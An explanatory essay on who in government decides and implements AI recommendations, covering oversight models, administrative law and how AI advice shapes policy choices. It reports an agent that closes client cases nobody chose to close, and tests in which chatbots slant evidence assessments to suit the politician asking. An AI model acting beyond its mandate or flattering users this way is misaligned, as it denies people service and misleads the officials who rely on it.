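# Human responsibility for implementing AI recommendations in government

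## Advising, deciding and implementing

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank applications, score the risk that a claim is fraudulent, draft rules and compare policy options. Many also hold that an official, not the system, should take the step that puts any such proposal into effect. This principle applies to a clerk handling one person's benefit and to a minister setting a national tax rate. People who discuss it use "decision", "oversight" and "responsibility" in several senses, which need to be distinguished first.

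### One benefit, three steps

Software in a benefits office might compare a claimant's file with tax records, find earnings that the claimant did not report, and display a recommendation to stop the payment because of probable undeclared income. A recommendation is an AI output that proposes what a public body should do. It changes nothing by itself, so if the caseworker who receives it is off sick that week, the claimant should still get the money.

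The caseworker opens the file, perhaps phones the claimant, and concludes that the claimant no longer meets the conditions in the law. This conclusion is the decision, and reaching it requires decision authority, meaning both the legal power to settle the question and the practical ability to settle it the other way. Implementation, the act that gives the decision effect, comes last. The claimant loses nothing until then, when the agency changes the record, sends a notice and withholds the next month's payment.

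These steps can be hard to tell apart in software. A single "confirm" button may record the decision and stop the payment at the same time. Or the software may stop the payment after ten days unless someone objects, so the recommendation can be implemented without anyone making a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction from recommendation, recommendation from decision, and decision from execution.

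The distinction matters more with AI agents, which can take actions in other computer systems as well as produce text. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which the distinction breaks down. A department sets up an agent only to draft replies to clients and route their cases, but some reply and routing actions in the department's ticketing system automatically mark a case as closed. During a surge in demand, the agent starts triggering closures that no one chose to make, some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen the files.

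A minister's choice has the same three steps, but it involves more people and takes longer. Suppose officials ask an AI system to rank four ways of reforming a childcare subsidy. The minister reads the ranking alongside the civil servants' advice and picks the second-ranked option. Implementing it then requires a signed order, a change to the payment software and new instructions to caseworkers, so months may pass before any family notices a difference.

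The larger difference is discretion, the room that a law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. The caseworker has little, since the claimant either earned the money or did not, while the minister choosing a childcare scheme has a great deal. The minister cannot find the correct scheme in a file, so any ranking of schemes depends on somebody's view of what counts as better.

### What early research on AI-designed policy left to people

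Two research projects from the early 2020s show how this works when an AI system designs the policy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy in which software agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. A second system, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket and learns by trial and error which rates best serve a chosen social goal. Meanwhile, the agents learn how to earn income and avoid tax under those rates. In simulation, the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over rates from the Saez framework, a prominent economic theory of optimal taxation. In experiments with paid human players, one of the planner's schedules roughly matched Saez on that trade-off and did better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

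Zheng and colleagues saw this as a possible new tool for governments. They declined to endorse the schedule for the real economy and did not say who would adopt such a schedule or on what authority. In a later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), they added that the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

The later version also shows that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the goal used to score them. On a utilitarian measure of welfare, the Saez taxes always scored higher than a stylised version of the US federal schedule. When the team used equality multiplied by productivity instead, the federal schedule often scored higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same caution about the planner's own results, which depend on the welfare function and on people not reacting in ways that the model leaves out. A minister who accepts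 such a ranking also accepts a goal that somebody else wrote into the software.

The result would also be hard to explain. In one of the simulated economies, the planner set its highest marginal tax rates, on average, for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest for the brackets on either side. The team wrote that these economies were too complex for anyone to explain the schedules intuitively. A finance minister who signed one would still have to defend it in parliament. In both versions, the researchers warned that someone could manipulate a future, larger system to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system".

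*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) directly addresses who implements AI recommendations. In the experiment, four players, often one rich and three poorer, chose each round how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI referee to win votes from simulated players that imitated human ones, then had real players vote between its scheme and alternatives. The AI scheme won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against shares in proportion to contributions. It won 54.5% against a scheme that rewarded players for the fraction of their own money they put in, but had no reliable lead over that scheme in the most unequal groups. It also won 63.3% of the votes against people trained as referees.

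Koster and colleagues rejected "AI government" outright. They separated policy development, where a system like theirs could help, from policy implementation, which they left to elected representatives. Human policy makers would be the final arbiters of whether a new scheme is safe, viable, fair or effective. The researchers had also kept some human control earlier in the process. People picked the rival schemes, and the researchers gave the AI referee no memory, partly so that people could read its rule off a simple chart. They use "implementation" to cover both choosing a scheme and putting it into effect, which is adequate for a legislature but too broad for a benefits office, where one click can do both.

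### Why an official

The principle is that AI may recommend an action, but an official with the authority to decide must do so before the recommendation is implemented. The case for this principle does not depend on officials having better ideas than the AI. Its supporters give several reasons, which do not all lead to the same rule.

One argument for having a person decide is based on democratic authorisation. Voters elect a parliament, parliament passes a statute, the statute gives a power to a minister or an agency, and the agency delegates it to the caseworker. Voters can remove the people at the top of that chain, and those people can remove the ones below. On this argument, software has no place in the chain. But a parliament could pass a law that lets a computer settle simple claims, and the chain would arguably still hold. The argument therefore gives better support for the claim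 that power must come from voters through this chain than for the claim that a person must look at every file.

Another reason is that the affected person must be able to contest the outcome. A claimant whose payment stops needs to hear why from someone who can be found wrong by a tribunal and can correct the mistake. The Government of Canada lists "difficulty explaining how outputs were produced and used" among the risks in decisions that affect rights, finances or access to services. A good appeal system could in principle supply the explanation afterwards, but claimants would go without the payment in the meantime, and those who never appealed would lose it permanently.

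Another reason to involve a person is that the rules do not foresee every case. Suppose the claimant's unreported "earnings" are two years of back pay from an employer who lost a lawsuit. Somebody has to work out what the law was for. This reason does call for a person to review individual files, though perhaps only the hard ones. The Canadian guide suggests that agents could pass ambiguous or borderline files to human decision makers for full review. But the sorting can fail, because the back pay may look like any other undeclared income in the data, and then the file never reaches the person who would have understood it.

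### Approving, monitoring, or setting the aims

Since the reasons conflict, governments have more than one way of having an official oversee an AI system. In the benefits office, the caseworker might approve each decision to stop a payment before it takes effect, which specialists call having a human in the loop. Alternatively, the system might stop payments by itself while a supervisor, called a human on the loop, monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. Or a senior manager might set the aims and limits, such as how large an income gap counts and how many errors the agency will tolerate, and review the monthly totals. This is roughly what people mean by a human in command.

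Kandikatla and Radeljić (*AI and Human Oversight*, 2025) match these arrangements to risk. They reserve monitoring for low-risk work, want a person in the loop where the stakes are medium or high, and describe command as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, as in public policy or defence. These labels are imprecise, so it is safer to ask what the official does and when. For example, their human in command is a clinical researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions, which looks a lot like case-by-case approval.

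The timing of human review matters most to the claimant. Approval comes before the payment stops but, as Kandikatla and Radeljić concede, it slows the whole process. A supervisor who monitors the system usually learns of the decision after the payment has stopped, and a manager who reads only totals may never learn of the case.

A Government of Canada guide uses meeting scheduling to show how easily software can move from advising to deciding and implementing. At the lowest level of autonomy, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second level, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it books the meeting and notifies the user afterwards, and at the highest, it keeps rescheduling within set limits as people's calendars change. The approval step disappears at the third level, where the user may mostly notice the convenience. For government work, the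 guide therefore calls for a confirmation step whenever an agent would send, publish, approve, spend or update a record, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action. Stopping a benefit does not meet this exception when the recipient needs the money for rent due within days.

Australia is more permissive. Its government's standard for AI agents, *Whole of AI lifecycle*, requires agencies to keep a human either in the loop or on the loop, so monitoring can be enough. Agencies must also make it possible for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

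### Three meanings of "responsible"

If the recommendation was wrong because the tax record belonged to another person with the same name, who is responsible for the stopped payment?

A caseworker who approves an AI recommendation is responsible in the sense that the law gave them the power to decide and they used it. Fault is separate, and may lie with a caseworker who never opened the file, the team that matched the records badly, or the manager who allowed three minutes per case. Answerability is the duty to explain the decision to a court, parliament, auditor or affected person and to bear the consequences. The agency has that duty at the tribunal and the minister may have it in parliament, even if neither was at fault.

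In a small office with paper files, one person might be responsible in all of these ways, but AI systems separate these kinds of responsibility. The Australian Government assigns "responsibilities", meaning tasks, to the agents and accountability to a human, "even where decisions are made autonomously across multiple steps". Under that rule, a named official may have to answer for a decision that no official made. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning from medical ethics about the "moral crumple zone", where the people nearest to an opaque system take the blame for its failures.

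### How governments phrased the principle in 2026

Official statements from 2026 agree in sentiment but differ on which act they reserve for people. *National guidance cautions Scottish public sector on AI use*, a 2026 report in the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, quotes the Scottish Government's statement that "people, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions". The guidance also warns against using AI "where decisions cannot be explained or properly reviewed", which protects claimants' ability to contest them. It is less clear whether "responsible" means making decisions or answering for them.

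The Australian addendum on AI agents, which the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced on 4 June, clearly treats human responsibility as answerability. Individual departments go further. The industry department's statement of August 2026 says that "Staff remain responsible for decisions and advice" and that they treat AI outputs as drafts or starting points, "not for decision-making". The statement is reproduced on the *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* page of APS AI Tracker, an independent site that logs such statements. The department also lists preparing draft recommendations for human consideration among its uses of AI, which is consistent with that rule only if a person does some real work between the draft and the decision. The social services department places its safeguard one step later, requiring a human to check every output before anyone applies it or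 acts on it, according to the summary on APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* page.

Canada's undated guide is the most explicit of the group, with "accountable public servants making final decisions and authorizing consequential actions". This wording leaves both the decision and the approval to implement it to public servants. Ireland restricts AI earlier, at the advice stage. Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reported in August that civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not generate answers with them for members of parliament or the media. Irish departments apparently want people to write replies to parliament from the first draft.

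### Formal and meaningful authority

A statute, a delegation and a button to press give officials formal authority over a decision, even if nobody in their office ever disagrees with the AI system. Meaningful human involvement also requires review by a person with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. Legislators and courts have tried to turn this standard into legal tests. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe this authority as independence to question and challenge the system's output, and they suspect that there may be little room to override it even in places that celebrate human intervention.

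Formal authority can also weaken in practice without any change to the rules. In its guide, the Government of Canada warns that employees under workload pressure may begin to treat recommendations or rankings as decisions, whether or not the outputs deserve trust, and that people who hand over a task for long enough become slower to notice when something is wrong. Psychologists study a closely related effect called automation bias. The government asks departments to plan and staff the oversight, allow for reviewers' fatigue, and occasionally have experts do an agent's work by hand for comparison.

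Two caseworkers may have the same job title and the same legal power to stop a benefit but work under different conditions. Suppose one has ten files today, sees the tax record behind each AI recommendation, and can leave a payment running without asking anyone. The other has eighty files, sees only the recommendation, and must justify in writing to a supervisor each payment left running, but not those stopped.

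## How law gives the decision to a person

The two caseworkers have the same legal power because someone delegated it to them properly. A social security act typically gives the power to stop a benefit to one office-holder, such as a minister or the head of a department, and allows delegation, often in writing, only to people in certain jobs. A caseworker outside that group cannot lawfully stop the payment, however clear the evidence. By default, a person who holds a delegated power may not pass it on unless the law allows it, a rule lawyers express in the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*.

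British ministers rarely need to delegate decisions to their officials in writing. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food manufacturer challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision, not the commissioners who held the power under the regulations. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. The minister must answer to Parliament for that decision and for leaving an important matter to someone too junior. Parliament can exclude this Carltona principle. For example, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Secretary of State to decide personally whether to issue an interception warrant.

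The principle probably does not extend to software. Lord Greene assumed an official of suitable rank and competence, whom the minister could question and, if necessary, move to other work. One could argue that a well-tested program is the modern equivalent of a competent junior official, but Parliament did not rely on that argument for social security. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for operating it.

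### Using the power personally

The official who holds a power must be the one who exercises it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to allow this, but followed a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The English High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. Lawyers call this acting under dictation. The housing minister could have consulted the agriculture minister, and even agreed with him, as long as the final judgment was the housing minister's own.

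A related rule forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion by treating a policy like a statute. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost roughly £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a ministry that handles many applications may have a firm policy if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

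Neither rule clearly covers AI recommendations. Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 allows a challenge when an official exercises a discretion "at the direction or behest of another person", but software is not a person. The Act also allows a challenge when an official applies a rule or policy without regard to the merits of the case. This seems closer, because a caseworker who stops every payment that the software flags is applying a rule, even if nobody wrote it down. But both grounds concern discretion, and a caseworker checking undeclared income has little discretion. The claimant's better complaint may be that nobody with the power to decide found that the claimant had earned the money.

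In *Morgan v United States* (1936), a dispute about what livestock brokers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The official had to consider the evidence and arguments, though assistants could sift them first. It can be hard to prove that an official failed to do this. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court disapproved of questioning the secretary of agriculture about how he had reached his decision. A lawyer who suspects that a caseworker approved an AI recommendation after four seconds may therefore do better to ask for the computer logs than for the caseworker's testimony.

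### The tax letter in Pintarich

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the more basic question of whether an agency has decided anything when a computer produces its letter and no official has the decision in mind. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest. An officer entered details into a template, and the system generated a letter offering to accept about A$839,000 if he paid by a certain date. The letter described this figure as including the interest. Mr Pintarich paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

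Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was the outward expression, but the officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change with the technology that agencies use to make decisions. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

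The requirement for a human mind helped the agency in this case, and the person who had trusted its letter lost. The majority thought the facts unusual, which was probably fair for a template letter in 2014, but they look less unusual now that AI systems draft correspondence. The same reasoning could also help claimants. An automated notice stopping a benefit might not count as a decision either, which would leave the agency with no legal basis for withholding the money. But the claimant would have to find out that no official had reached a conclusion, and then prove it in court.

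### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Legislators have also written rules specifically for automation. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to stop someone's benefit clearly meets this test. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

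The word "solely" lets agencies avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines finalised in 2018. They advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Under these guidelines, the person who produced the score can still argue that someone else made the decision.

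The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, the agency disclosed her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

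The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, even if the applicant does not object. The judges also reasoned that if scoring were only preparation, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

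After SCHUFA, an employee's signature protects an organisation less than it used to, because it also matters how much the outcome depends on the score. The court set no percentage, so it remains unclear how much dependence is too much. A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) questioned whether a credit score can count as a decision at all, and noted that the court relied on the referring court's account of how banks used the scores.

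The case also concerned private companies, and the court worried about a gap in protection because one organisation calculated the score and another acted on it. A city that receives fraud scores from a national agency is in much the same position as the bank. The benefits office is a harder case if it runs its own scoring software, since it can explain the score and has the power to decide. A claimant there might do better to argue that the caseworker's review was a token one.

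Public bodies can also ask their national legislature for an exception that authorises fully automated decisions. The GDPR's recitals mention monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as possible uses. The CJEU held that such a law must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. It must also respect the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy. EU law can therefore accept a benefit decision that no person made, provided that a legislature has authorised it and a person will look at it on request.

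Article 22 may change because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, read the proposal as moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks with the European Parliament could start only once Parliament had settled its own position. The original Article 22 was therefore still the law then.

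### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of its version with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

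This puts into statute what the European authorities had left in guidelines. It does not specify the time, information or competence a reviewer needs, and a minister may make regulations setting out which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore make the standard stricter or declare that a fairly cursory review is enough.

The UK also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records, so an agency has more freedom to automate assessments of earnings than of disability. In both cases, a claimant who does not know to ask for human intervention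 may never receive it.

### Oversight as a design requirement in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, usually the companies that develop them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current text. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation. The article also requires systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, especially systems that give recommendations for people to act on.

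For the benefits office, this means the software must provide a usable way to reject a recommendation and enough information to judge it. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every result. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law may waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

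The design duty does little to help a caseworker with eighty files. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for relying on providers when the causes of automation bias include the context in which people work. It also criticises the Act for creating an awareness duty that is hard to enforce. Article 26 also places a duty on the organisations that use these systems, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could read "support" to include a manageable caseload, but the text sets no minimum time per file.

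These duties do not yet bind the benefits office. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules do not apply to a system already in use on the relevant date until someone significantly changes its design. If the system is meant for public authorities, however, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

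### The United States and Canada grade decisions by impact

The United States relies on instructions to agencies. In *United States*, a 2026 survey of American law, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman found no national legislation that sets out a legal basis for public bodies to use AI. Federal executive-branch agencies must instead follow the president's executive orders and memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The main one is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum numbered M-25-21, which replaced the Biden administration's version.

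Its stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As in SCHUFA, the weight of the output matters, and an agency cannot avoid this classification by adding a human reviewer. OMB presumes that several uses are high-impact, including deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit and detecting benefit fraud. In the federal inventory as updated in April 2026, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

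For high-impact uses of AI, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, train the staff who operate it and monitor the results. An official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had a year from April 2025 to document all this, and must stop using AI that does not comply.

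The memorandum lets agencies decide which oversight is suitable and does not require an official to make each decision. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small pilot programmes are exempt if that officer certifies them. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A program that stops payments whenever two income figures differ could therefore fall outside the memorandum, even though it harms a claimant as much as a more sophisticated one would.

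Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, specifies when a person must make the final decision. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects are likely to be. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

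Under the directive, whether a person must make the decision therefore depends on how the department first scores the system. A department may consider a stopped benefit easy to reverse because it can pay the arrears later, and conclude that no human decision is needed. A claimant who lost their home in the meantime would score the effects as harder to reverse. Like the American memorandum, the directive is an instruction to government departments rather than an act of parliament.

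### Laws that let the computer decide

Some legislatures have expressly allowed fully automated decisions and attributed them to an official by statute. Australia does this with deeming clauses, which treat a computer's decision as if an office-holder had made it. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and those decisions are treated as the department head's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister and certain visa decisions.

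A deeming clause avoids the problem in *Pintarich* for the decisions it covers. The claimant has a decision to appeal and an office-holder to name in the appeal, even though nobody went through a mental process to reach the decision. But the department head is the decision-maker only by legal fiction. They may learn about the case only when the appeal arrives, and they cannot explain reasoning that never took place. Under the Migration Act, if the program was not working correctly, the minister may substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant.

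Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act fully automatically only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for judgment in assessing the facts. For example, a computer may calculate a sum that follows directly from the tax code, but section 35a does not let it decide whether to waive the debt out of fairness. The Australian social security clause has no such restriction and covers any decision the department head may make under the social security law.

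The German approach explains well why a person is needed, since it reserves human work for decisions where officials have a real choice. Its weakness is unusual cases, such as the back pay that looked like undeclared income. German law partly addresses this by requiring authorities that use automatic systems to consider relevant facts that a person has supplied and the system would miss. Taxpayers can enter such facts in a free-text field on their return, which then goes to an official rather than being fully automated. This helps people who know that their case is unusual and can explain why.

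### AI advice on general policy

Most of these rules do not apply to the minister choosing a childcare scheme. Article 22 and its UK replacement protect a particular person from a decision about them. Canada's directive covers decisions about a department's clients, and section 35a covers administrative acts, which typically settle individual cases. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for a benefit, but not advising a minister on what the eligibility rules should be. Several of these laws may apply when an AI system recommends stopping one family's payment, but possibly none applies when it recommends a new rule that ends payments to 50,000 families and caseworkers then apply that rule by hand.

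The American memorandum may cover more, because its definition of high-impact AI includes effects on health, safety and critical infrastructure as well as on individual rights. AI might qualify if its output served as a principal basis for a new drug safety rule. Much policy work would still fall outside the definition. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman found that about 40% of the uses in the 2024 federal inventory were for internal support, a category that can include research and gathering information for policy decisions. An analyst's AI-written summary can influence a rule even if no one can show that it was a principal basis for the rule.

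The older doctrines do cover general decisions when a minister uses a statutory power. A minister who adopted whatever option the software ranked highest, without considering the alternatives, might be fettering their discretion. English courts also require ministers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves, a duty that lawyers trace to *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976). Those steps might include asking what goal the ranking served. But courts give ministers a good deal of latitude over how much to ask, and a short briefing note that mentions the ranking's assumptions could well satisfy a court.

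In the United States, agencies making rules must give reasons and support them with a record that a court can examine. Caputo argues that these duties preserve some accountability but have become very burdensome. Changing one number in the air quality standard for fine particles recently took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. Courts reviewing such a record often ask whether the agency's reasoning is plausible rather than whether it is correct, and an AI system can produce plausible reasons for almost any option. Caputo therefore proposes that the record include a dossier on the purpose, versions, testing and monitoring of each AI system an agency uses in an administrative action. A court could then at least see which system the agency relied on and how well it had performed.

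The law constrains a minister less when the recommendation needs a new act of parliament. A British minister who copies an AI system's top-ranked childcare scheme into a bill is not using a statutory power, so the rules against dictation and fettering do not apply. Members of parliament can question the minister and vote the bill down, but neither the UK's data protection rules nor the Carltona principle requires the minister to tell them that an AI system chose the scheme.

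## How AI advice shapes a decision before it is made

Before a minister picks the second of four ranked childcare schemes, someone or something has already narrowed the possible schemes to four, written a paragraph about each and selected the studies to mention. The minister still makes a choice, both in law and probably in their own mind. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four jobs that language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do in policymaking: collecting material, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting text. A model can do all four jobs before the minister sees the options.

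### Options, evidence and wording

Suppose officials asked an AI system for ways to make childcare cheaper, and it proposed a voucher, a tax credit, free hours and a larger subsidy. None of these does much for a town that has no nursery places. Building nurseries is missing from the list because the question was about price, so nobody decided against it. The minister can overrule the system's ranking, but would have to think of building nurseries unprompted.

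Civil servants have always filtered options for ministers, sometimes badly. One difference with AI may be that many offices now use the same filter. If officials in several departments put similar questions to similar chatbots, they may get similar answers, which a minister could mistake for independent agreement. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms in Germany and Switzerland, raises this risk in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* It adds that senior people may receive such answers without anyone below them having weighed the trade-offs.

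An AI summary can also make evidence seem to apply more widely than it does. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis, cites research by Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific studies often left out details limiting a study's scope and overgeneralised its conclusions. A summary might reduce a childcare trial among single parents in one city to "free hours raise employment". Policymakers may not notice the omission. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports an experiment, which did not involve AI, in which a programme's effect size, context and feasibility influenced policymakers' recommendations most. A large effect presented without its caveats could therefore strongly influence what they recommend.

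The order and wording of AI advice also matter, at least for the general public. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read search results on publicly debated issues, and some also saw an AI summary that took a side. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its position than those who saw none. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no such difference to policy support. A minister's first impression of a scheme may therefore be easier to influence than their view of what the government should do.

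### What ministers ask chatbots

Members of parliament who want to know how a question was framed would need to see the prompt, the text typed into the chatbot. AlgorithmWatch used German freedom of information law to request the prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots in that role.

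Wildberger had given the newspaper Die Zeit a different account, saying that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. The two statements are compatible only if none of this counts as ministerial work, which AlgorithmWatch finds hard to accept. Neither statement shows whether a chatbot changed any of his decisions.

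The research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister, and the chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published. In the UK, New Scientist magazine did obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked seven questions, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. The podcast question is harmless, but in the one about businesses Kyle was asking a chatbot to diagnose a policy problem, and the diagnosis could influence which remedies look sensible. The government later rejected broader requests for prompts as "vexatious".

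The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know a chatbot's prompts, data and programming, because all three shape its results, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to form a policy. This is a good argument for disclosing prompts that lead to an official briefing, but a weaker one for disclosing a minister's half-formed ideas, because a minister who expects to read them in a newspaper may stop asking basic questions or switch to a private account.

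Claims about a chatbot's influence on a decision are hard to settle without the prompts. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the numbers, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch repeats the suggestion that the administration got its tariffs from a chatbot, but concedes that nobody can prove it. The chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic, and an official could have come up with something that simple unaided.

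### Answers that fit the person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want. AlgorithmWatch tested for it with prompts like those officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asks a chatbot to draft replies to two politicians' offices about regulating AI. The reply to the office of Saskia Esken (centre-left SPD) concluded that the evidence better supported strong regulation, while the reply to the office of Friedrich Merz (centre-right CDU) concluded that it better supported caution. Both emails had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties, and both replies expressed medium confidence.

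AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also stated different concerns. The concern in the email from Esken's office was that weak rules would entrench large companies, while in the one from Merz's office it was the burden of sweeping rules. The test therefore cannot show whether the chatbot responded to the name, the party or the stated concern. Any of these would be a problem for the analyst, since the evidence on regulation is the same whoever asks about it.

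The tests were also small, and AlgorithmWatch ran them to illustrate a risk, not to measure how often it occurs. Similar changes sometimes made no difference, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular view. Still, some guidance AlgorithmWatch reviewed encourages officials to add context such as the name of the minister they are briefing. An official who follows this advice may get a more useful format but a less reliable assessment of the evidence.

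Another of the group's tests changed only the stated source of an argument. A chatbot rated a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. It rated the same words 0.58 when the prompt attributed them to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which usually opposes nuclear power. Its explanation was that the foundation was unlikely to hold such a view. Many people would instead find an argument stronger if it had persuaded an opponent.

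*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) calls this coherence bias. Loi, who worked on the AlgorithmWatch tests, also reports a later preregistered study of five chat systems, in which the source's effect on ratings again depended on the argument's content. He does not want models to ignore sources entirely, because who makes an argument can be relevant. But a tool that marks down politicians for breaking with their party would be of little help to officials looking for support across party lines.

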